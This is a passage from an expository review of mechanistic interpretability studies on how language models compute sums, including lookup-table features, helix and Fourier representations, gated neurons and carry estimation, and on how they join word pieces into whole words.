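Lindsey and colleagues call the "6 plus 9" feature a lookup table feature, comparing it to the single-digit addition table that many people know by heart. The feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where one period had begun at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995.

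A model could have memorised that citation. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature and activated the one for "9 plus 9" instead. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. A memorised citation would not explain such a specific change.

Unlike a value retrieved from a pure store, the output of a table entry also need not be the model's answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27.

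Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. A more important limitation here is that transcoders are biased towards table-like features. The interventions took place in the original model, so they show that the directions these features write affect its answers, but not that the original layers contain one unit for each table entry.

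### The same features in raw neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for arithmetic features among the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of using the transcoder. They ran all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then calculated how often a neuron contributed more to a random sum with a given last digit than to one with a different last digit. A neuron unrelated to that digit would score 0.5.

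For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. A very low score is just as informative as a very high one, because it means the neuron's contribution is reliably smaller for that digit. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest they may track the approximate sum instead, which would match the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

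They also searched for neurons that respond to the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. Apart from 10, only 2 and 5 gave clear results, with one neuron each, and those remainders follow from the last digit because 2 and 5 divide 10. Scores for 3, 7 and 9 were close to chance. The catalogue of heuristics allows remainders for divisors such as 7, 11 and 13. These results cast some doubt on those entries, although the search covered only addition.

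Many pairs of digits can activate the same last-digit neuron for the sum, whereas a table entry such as "6 plus 9" is specific to one pair. Arora and colleagues searched by properties of the sum, so their study confirms the table's outputs in raw neurons but not its entries for specific pairs.

The study also shows how easy it is to mislabel an arithmetic neuron. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 reliably indicates that a sum ends in 7. But a language model, working from texts that activate the neuron, described it as responding to years ending in 7 in discussions of US presidents or historical timelines. The original key-value study also judged neurons by the texts that activated them most, so its method would have classified this neuron as a memory for dates.

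### One digit at a time

Models may also handle digits other than the last one separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one place, such as the units. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer they examined belonged to a group for the units, tens or hundreds, and the groups were largely distinct. This is far more than the 1.5% that sufficed in the work on heuristics, but the two figures measure different things, because a neuron can be sensitive to a digit without the answer depending on that neuron.

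They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, while giving the units group the activations it has for 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often swaps like this gave exactly the predicted answer across 200 additions.

| Digit group swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
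| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

Baeumel and colleagues chose the group size that worked best in each case, so these figures are somewhat favourable. Even so, the swaps often did not change the answer, especially in the largest model. When the answer did change, it mostly changed in the intended digit, which is hard to explain if the model retrieves each sum whole.

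None of these problems involved carrying. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the units activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer that gained the most was 572, which has the new last digit but not the carried 1. If Llama combined a rough size with an exact last digit by choosing the nearest match, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, 582 should have gained the most, because it is closer to the correct answer, 578. So Llama may work more strictly by digits than Haiku does, with other components handling the carry.

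Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are often parts of these digit groups. Neuron 136 in layer 19, for example, belongs to the units group and fires when the result is even, which depends only on its last digit. Neuron 2705 in layer 23 belongs to the hundreds group and fires for results from 900 to 999. They examined only a small number of neurons by eye, but the idea is plausible, and it would mean that the bag of heuristics is partly organized by digit.

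### Symbols, code and words

A heuristic that worked only for problems written as "226 − 68 =" would look more like a memorised template than a step in a calculation. Naganna and colleagues therefore gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories, and compared which neurons were important for each format. The formats shared a core set of neurons, with overlap greatest among the top 50 to 100 per layer and falling as the researchers included less important ones.

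For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer was enough to preserve nearly all of the right answer's score. Setting just those neurons to their average values quickly destroyed that score, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

The format of a problem still affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of multiplications written as code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved as code or in words but failed in symbols. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

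They conclude that a single circuit serves all formats and that failures come from its activations, not from the model using a different circuit. The repairs are weaker support for this than they seem. Many of these neurons promote particular answers, so copying their activations from a successful run largely copies the answer. That would fix the failure even if the neurons only passed on a result that other components had looked up.

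The neurons' roles also vary more across formats than their importance does. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, though for addition it was 53.9%. A neuron can belong to several families, and the partial overlap was much higher than chance, so most neurons probably do similar work in each format. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the same neurons matter in all three.

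### What one entry of the table does

Whether the feature for "6 plus 9" is lookup or computation depends on the problem it is supposed to solve. If the problem is finding the last digit of a sum, the input is one of 100 possible pairs of digits. The feature holds the answer for 6 and 9 in either order, but doesn't help with 6 and 8. If the model had never learned an entry, the other entries would not provide the answer. By the definition used here, that is lookup, so the label Lindsey and colleagues chose is correct.

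Among the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, 20,000 have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and the same feature supplies the last digit of the sum for all of them. It can therefore help with 346 + 589 even if that sum was not in the training data. The feature applies only to the last digit of each number, and other features handle the rest, so for the whole sum it is one step of a computation.

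Removing the "6 plus 9" feature should therefore make the last digit wrong in up to 20,000 sums but leave their approximate size intact. The change from 1995 to 1998 fits this prediction.

A supporter of the memory view could reply that the model still gets its digits by recall, and that combining recalled pieces is what memories do. The model may well recall its digits. But if combining them also counts as memory, then so does the school method of addition, and nobody would say that a child who knows the single-digit addition table has memorised the answer to 346 + 589. The evidence from all these models is against the claim that they store the answers to whole sums, though they may store the answers for pairs of digits.

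A model could also compute the last digit by a rule instead of looking it up in a table. The small networks that learned modular addition did it by adding angles, and adding last digits is addition modulo 10. Other researchers have found that large models represent numbers on a helix. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that keep accuracy at 86% when every other neuron in their layer is set to zero, and these neurons seem to work with repeating cycles. If the model does use a rule, the "6 plus 9" feature could be a transcoder's description of one small region of a smooth function, and the original layers might contain no separate entry for 6 plus 9.

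## Arithmetic in large models: neurons that build the sum from periodic parts

The small networks that learned modular addition placed each number on several circles and added the angles. Large language models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles. In one of these models, a small group of feed-forward neurons seems to add numbers by combining those positions. If so, a feature for "6 plus 9" may describe part of a rule rather than an entry in a lookup table.

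A Fourier feature is the sine and cosine of a number's position in a repeating cycle, and its period is the length of that cycle. With a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so the feature gives the last digit. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

### Waves in the output scores

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It solved 99.74% of the sums held back for testing. The fine-tuning data contained 80% of all pairs, so even a table that treated 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 as one entry would miss about a fifth of the held-out sums. (The model may have seen some of them in its original training.)

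When the researchers applied the logit lens between layers 20 and 30, the leading answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers refined it. For 15 + 93, feed-forward layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and most feed-forward layers gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. Any list of scores for the numbers 0 to 520 can be written as a sum of waves, and here the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

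Zhou and colleagues then removed either the short waves (periods up to about 10) or the long waves from each kind of layer's contribution to the scores. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |

"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" concludes that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly determine its remainders, such as the remainder on division by 10, which is the last digit. The claim about size is well supported, but the claim about remainders is less secure. Filtering out the short-period components from both kinds of layer does far more damage than filtering them out of attention alone, so the feed-forward layers must also contribute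 to the remainders, with attention compensating when that contribution is removed. The filter also removes only what the unembedding can read, so it could miss a last digit that a feed-forward layer computes and passes to a later attention layer in another form.

The circles come from pretraining. A GPT-2 Small reached 54% accuracy when trained on sums from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from a pretrained model and kept fixed. The embeddings contain no sums, but their structure greatly affected whether the rest of the network learned to add.

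Periodic embeddings alone don't show that a model adds angles. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fourier structure is universal in language models' representations of numbers, but models that share it can differ fundamentally in how usable it is. Models trained from scratch to give sums as a single token can succeed with several strategies, and their representations depend on the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Researchers have to intervene on a trained model's circular representations to find out how it uses them.

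### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the residual stream at a number a by the formula

helix(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) is the list

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100).

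The list contains the number a itself, which gives a straight line, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which give four circles. The matrix C, fitted separately at each layer, maps these nine values to a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. With the line and only one circle, the points would trace a helix as a increases.

To test the formula, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the changed sum, and overwrote the activation at that number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original sum's answer.

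| What replaced the activation | Largest rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The complete activation from the original sum | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, so a formula of the same size is hard-pressed to match them. The helix does better than they do on addition, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On some other tasks the helix did worse than the principal components, with 5.16 against 6.65 for multiplying by 1.5 and 4.55 against 5.24 for dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder. The formula seems to capture most of what GPT-J uses for addition but to miss something it uses for multiplication and division.

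In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build helix(a + b), and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark place the boundary after layer 18 because helix(a + b) fits the outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly well, and those outputs act mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of the effect on the answer is direct.

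Five attention heads, four of them in layers 24 to 26, pass helix(a + b) from earlier feed-forward layers to the output. The late attention layers in GPT-2 XL may likewise pass on a last digit that feed-forward layers have computed, which would explain why attention seemed to compute the remainders in that model.

These results don't show how layers 14 to 18 produce helix(a + b) from helix(a) and helix(b), since a layer that stored every sum in a table could also write helix(a + b). Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked at single neurons, and found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their averages. They modelled the input to σ in each of these neurons as a sum of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with this formula kept about 75% of the performance.

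The formula describes the weighted sum that each neuron computes before applying σ. Separate waves in a and in b can't add up to a wave in a + b, so the essential step happens when the neurons apply σ. The researchers suspect that this step uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate it. They also found that helix(a + b) explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because its feed-forward layers are gated.

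### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B more closely. They compared how it handles plain sums with how it handles questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle of twelve months, although earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles of their own.

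The model got every month right when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum was larger. This suggests that the model isn't simply moving around a circle of months, where the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for small subspaces, of at most 16 dimensions, that each hold one part of the problem, such as the starting month. They trained each subspace so that overwriting it would change only that part. For example, they ran the model on "two months after April" but replaced the contents of the subspace for the starting month with those from "six months after October". If the subspace holds the starting month, the model should answer December.

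Swapping the starting point or the number of steps just before feed-forward layer 18 gave the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time in the three calendar tasks. After that layer, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the result now worked in 85% of cases for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. So this one feed-forward layer does much of the combining of the starting point with the number of steps. In plain sums, swapping a single number before layer 18 worked only 62% to 64% of the time, which suggests that earlier layers had already begun to combine the two numbers.

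The best evidence that the result is an ordinary number comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patches like this produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a patch. For weekdays and hours, they produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

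The reverse patch copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of such cases the model gave the expected number, here 14, or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3. When the model got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, the patch still revealed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases.

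Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of a plain sum for every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is the natural period of a week, a year or a day. They then used the same probes to steer the model on the calendar tasks. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the sines and cosines to their values for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked well in all the tasks.

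But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the results varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets with "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "Three months after January". Other information about the answer must remain after the intervention, so the circles at layer 18 only partly determine the answer.

### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each value vector in layer 18 lies in the subspace that holds the result of a plain sum. They chose a cut-off by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons that passed the same cut-off for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

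| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The rest of the layer adds little to these tasks. Most of the additional errors in plain sums involve two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Accuracy stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, which means other layers can do part of the computation.

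Each neuron's activation rises and falls with one of the six periods as the sum increases, and its value vector points into the plane of the circle with the same period. This pattern holds in all four tasks, although it is harder to see where the sums cover a small range.

### How a gate multiplies

The neurons in this layer are gated, so each has activation σ(g · x)(u · x), where g and u are its two reading vectors. In the calendar tasks, 17 of the 28 neurons mostly read the starting point through one of these vectors and the number of steps through the other. For example, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other reading responds when the number of steps is one more than a multiple of 5. Both respond to six hours after 15:00, which is 21:00, and 21 is also one more than a multiple of 5.

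The algebra shows why this helps. Let w be the angle per step, and suppose that one reading is a wave in a and the other a wave in b, with peaks shifted by α and β. Their product is

cos(wa − α) · cos(wb − β) = ½ cos(w(a + b) − α − β) + ½ cos(w(a − b) − α + β).

The first term on the right is a wave in the sum, and the other is a wave in the difference. The difference term carries no information about the sum and has to cancel out across neurons, as the leftover terms do in the small networks.

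A single neuron supplies only about half of the product, because Llama's σ maps negative inputs to values near zero. A second neuron with both reading vectors reversed would supply the rest. Because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the two activations σ(z)y and σ(−z)(−y) add up to exactly zy. It is unclear whether the 28 neurons form such pairs.

The two readings are less cleanly separated for plain sums, where all 28 neurons read both numbers through both vectors. Multiplying two mixed readings still gives products of a wave in a and a wave in b, along with unwanted terms. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons multiply, but have not derived the layer's output from its weights, whereas Yip and colleagues did so for a small network.

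Neuron 8887 on its own could pass for a table entry recording that 0 plus 1 is 1 for remainders after division by 5. A full table of this kind needs 25 entries, one for each pair of remainders, but only six of the 28 neurons have period 5. Six are enough because each value vector acts as an arrow in the plane of the circle. The activations stretch, shrink or reverse the arrows, and the sum of all six points roughly towards the right remainder. A table for last digits would need 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter, and both numbers exceed the 28 neurons. These counts don't rule out a table, because a layer could spread entries over shared neurons, but that wouldn't explain why the activations follow waves.

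### Adding 18 and 4

Feucht and colleagues plotted the arrows for "four hours after 18:00" on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The table shows where each arrow should point. A number's angle is 360° times the number divided by the period, minus any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers up to 100 with that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
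| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

The circle with period 20 leaves five candidates, and the circles with longer periods narrow these to 22. But 22 and 122 fall at the same point on every circle, because all six periods divide 100. This would explain why some patched sums came out as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because dates and times never require them. If the model looked up whole sums in a table, there would be no particular reason for it to confuse 14 with 114.

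As in the small networks, the short circles help by separating neighbouring numbers, which almost coincide on a long circle. If all six circles count equally, 22 scores 6 and 23 scores 3.06. Without the circle for period 2, the scores are 5 and 4.06, so 22's lead shrinks by about two thirds. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed the two neurons with period 2, some of the model's probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

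These two neurons also show that judging a neuron by its value vector alone can get its effect backwards. Within the result subspace, the value vectors of neurons 10297 and 1712 point in almost exactly the same direction, which favours odd numbers. But 1712's activation is always negative, so it promotes even numbers.

### One adder for four tasks

These results are strong evidence against separate stores for months, weekdays, hours and sums in this model. Disabling the neurons for plain sums lowers accuracy on months from 81% to 37%, whereas with separate stores, months and weekdays would be largely unaffected. Copying a result from one task to another should also produce nonsense if the stores were separate, since a store of months would have no reason to contain the number 14.

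The neurons' activations repeat with a few fixed periods, and their outputs add as vectors. The case against a single table of sums for every task rests on this organisation.

The steps before and after the addition may well be lookup. Nothing about the word "August" implies the number 8, so the model must have stored that link. It is unknown how the model converts 14 to February, a step Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. The model is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it may have no general method for removing full cycles. Its accuracy on months is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 12 to 24, and 31% for larger sums. Either a partial table with weaker entries for less common sums or an unreliable rule would produce this pattern.

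The researchers say they can't explain the numbering of the weekdays. The patches worked best with Monday as 5, while the steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The same 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the explanation is less complete than for months.

Feucht and colleagues tested only forward steps, in one model, with fairly small numbers. Fourier features are common in language models, but other models may not add with a compact group of neurons in one layer. In GPT-J, addition seems to extend over layers 14 to 18.

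### Heuristics and circles

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied some of the same models, concluded that the models do use an algorithm, called the clock. Most of the findings behind the two conclusions are compatible, even though the conclusions themselves sound incompatible.

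A neuron that reads a circle can look exactly like a heuristic. Suppose the stream already represents a result n on a circle of period 10, and a neuron computes

ReLU(cos(36° · (n − 8)) − 0.9).

The neuron fires only when n ends in 8, where the cosine is 1, so it implements the heuristic "the result ends in 8". When n ends in 7 or 9, the cosine is 0.81, which is too low to make the neuron fire. A neuron for even results can use the circle of period 2 in the same way, and one for results between 150 and 180 can use a long wave that peaks around 165.

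This also explains how a heuristic neuron can respond to a property of the result that no weighted sum of the two numbers reveals. Earlier layers have already put the result on the circles. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 19 to 27 read helix(a + b), and many of the clearest heuristic neurons in Llama are in similarly late layers.

The catalogued heuristics are consistent with neurons building sums from periodic parts. Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition whether a sum is written in symbols, code or words. For sums in symbols, 808 of these neurons matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 a remainder and 387 a range, with some neurons counted more than once. Digit patterns and remainders both repeat at fixed intervals. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, which are also periodic.

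The periodic and heuristic accounts mostly describe one process at different levels, and to some extent in different layers. The periodic account explains how the model builds the sum, and the heuristic account describes how later neurons turn that sum into a choice of answer. This interpretation combines separate studies of different models rather than matching the accounts neuron by neuron within one model. For multiplication and division, where the helix leaves more unexplained, the heuristic account remains better supported.

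One result fits poorly with smooth circles. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in the units activations from a sum with a carry, the answer that gained most in Llama 3 8B was 572. Short circles pointing to a last digit of 2 and long ones still pointing to 578 would favour 582 instead. The model must therefore hold something more like a separate tens digit, at least by the layers where the researchers intervened. Later layers may convert positions on circles into digits, but no experiment described here shows this.

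### Longer sums and carries

When each number is a single token, the model produces the whole answer at once. On the periodic account, it does this without carrying, so the tens digit of 18 + 4 comes from the circles with longer periods, not from a 1 carried over from the units. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that could detect carries and read sums with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19, but could read the separate digits of the result well only after about layer 28. This timing is consistent with middle layers computing the sum and late layers converting it into digits. Yan takes this as support for computation over memorisation, but probes alone can't distinguish the two.

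When adding long numbers, a model that writes one digit at a time from the left also has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. There are about 10³⁰ such problems, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them, but it still got about 86% of the digits right.

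Each digit depends on the total of its own column and the carry from the right. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds digit Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, which gives a 6, and the full answer is 651.

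They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds. Mistakes should then cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they do. With the best-fitting typical error, about 0.05, the model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time when Φ is 0.98 and almost never when it is 1.5. If the model retrieved carries from a table, there would be no obvious reason for its mistakes to follow this pattern.

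The column totals are much more reliable than the carries. When Wen and colleagues reconstructed each digit from probes for the column total and the carry, 86.7% of the digits were right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, but supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. A model could hold the column totals in a table, since three digits have only 1,000 combinations. The carry behaves more like a quantity that the model estimates from several columns.

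The circles may not last to the end of the computation. In the final layer of Qwen3-4B, 0 and 9 lie far apart, although they are neighbours on a circle of period 10. Wen and colleagues did not trace the carry to particular components, so it is unclear whether feed-forward layers estimate it or attention does so while gathering the digits.

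## Joining word pieces into words: stored entries or composition

A model can learn a rule for addition, but no rule gives the meaning of "folder" from its letters. Models still often have to get from fragments to meanings, because tokenizers split rarer words by letter statistics, without regard to meaning. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Before the model can use what it has learned about such a word, it has to combine the pieces into one representation, usually at the position of the last piece. This is called detokenization, and it is the first of the four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed.

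Researchers disagree about what feed-forward layers do when a model joins word pieces into words. On the retrieval account, attention collects the pieces and the feed-forward layers fetch a stored representation of the word. On the composition account, the feed-forward layers build that representation from the pieces.

### Word-pair neurons and erased tokens

According to Kamoda and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons that respond to words such as "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported a search of Pythia models for neurons that respond to any of 21 compounds, such as "social security", but not to pairs that share only one of the two words. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

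On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron that responds to "prime factors" had 16 of its 20 strongest activations on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at its top examples would miss its response to "prime factors".

A single neuron of this kind can't identify "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separate it almost perfectly from everything else. If the model uses such sums, it is doing lookup with each entry spread over shared neurons, because a detector for "social security" doesn't help detect "prime factors". Consistent with this, neurons in Pythia's early layers tend to have both large input weights and large negative biases, which a neuron needs to fire only for a pair. All of this evidence is correlational, though.

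Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a different sign of detokenization. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to read the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last piece of a multi-token word or name but not at other positions, so the model seems to overwrite the pieces there.

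They also argue that the model must have stored the connection between word pieces and meaning somewhere, because the meaning of "patrolling", for example, can't be predicted from "pat" and "rolling". The argument is strong, but it doesn't depend on the erasure, which would look the same whether the model retrieved the new representation or composed it. Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a word has an entry. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B, they recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

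### Retrieval from an inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue that models have an inner lexicon that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each in a position where it normally occurs, so "ing" still came last. A simple classifier that compared the vector at the last token with labelled examples was right 89% of the time at layer 13. For words of three or more tokens, a classifier using the second-to-last token was right only 61% of the time, so most of the signal appears once the word is complete.

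This is good evidence that the model has stored something about individual words, because a rule that joined any two pieces would not treat real words differently. It doesn't show that the information is stored in the feed-forward layers, and some of it is probably in attention. In GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues found attention heads that link "tarian" to "Liber", and "iens" to both "sap" and "Al".

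Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the layer where the whole word appears. They split single-token words at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the input embeddings of all tokens. They counted the word as recovered if the closest embedding was the one for "cats". They repeated this with typos, which also break a word into unusual pieces.

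Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so the researchers inserted the vector from the last piece into a prompt for repeating a word and checked whether the model wrote out the full word. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B.

| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split at random | over 80% | 93.2% |
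| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Word the tokenizer splits | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row shows that one vector is often enough to identify a word that the model normally receives in pieces. The remaining 22.6% of these words may be missing from the lexicon, or the repetition test may fail to detect them.

To connect the lexicon to feed-forward layers, Kaplan and colleagues compared the layers' outputs with the embeddings in the same way. In the typo experiment, the output of at least one feed-forward layer matched the intended word in 70% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 85%), usually a few layers before the residual stream did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and zeroed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs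 had almost no effect.

This result is partly circular, because the researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards the word and then measured whether the stream still pointed towards it. To avoid this problem, a second test split the names of countries into word pieces and asked the model for their capitals. The model was right 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% with random feed-forward outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that matched the country's name removed. The model therefore relies on these outputs to identify the country in the question.

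Neither test shows that the layers retrieved the outputs from a store. A layer that composed "eating" from "eat" and "ing" would also write a vector close to "eating", and removing that layer would do the same damage. "Eating" and "connection" are also a poor test of whether a model needs an entry for each word, because they are among the words it could most easily build with a suffix rule.

Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft", meaning that a word's representation may combine several vectors and come from more than one layer. This is a weaker claim than saying that each word is stored in a single neuron, or even a single layer.

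### Composition in the second block

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) propose that the feed-forward layer composes words from their pieces. They collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens for Llama 2-7B, split each into two pieces, and ran the model on both versions. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word. It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

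Canonicity predicts the model's behavior well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The high-scoring splits are not always the ones an English speaker would choose. "Sh" plus "own" scores 0.96, and the model continues it much as it continues "shown". "Show" plus "n" scores only 0.29, because the model treats the "n" as the start of another word, such as "nights".

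To separate the role of attention from that of the feed-forward layer, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of split words that share a piece, where one split works and the other fails. "Poor" and "error" share the second piece, "or". The feed-forward layer at that position starts from the same token in both words, so any difference must come from the information attention brings over from the first piece. "Folder" and "food" share the first piece, "fo", so attention brings over nearly the same information and the difference lies in the second piece.

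They then copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. The score is the share of the gap this closes,

(s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed),

where s is the similarity to the successful word's intact vector. For example, copying the attention output of layer 1 from "poor" into "error", and likewise for the other pairs of this kind, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs averaged 0.91, so the copying closed 53% of the gap. (Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is in the second block.)

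| Pieces that differ | Works | Fails | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| Second | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

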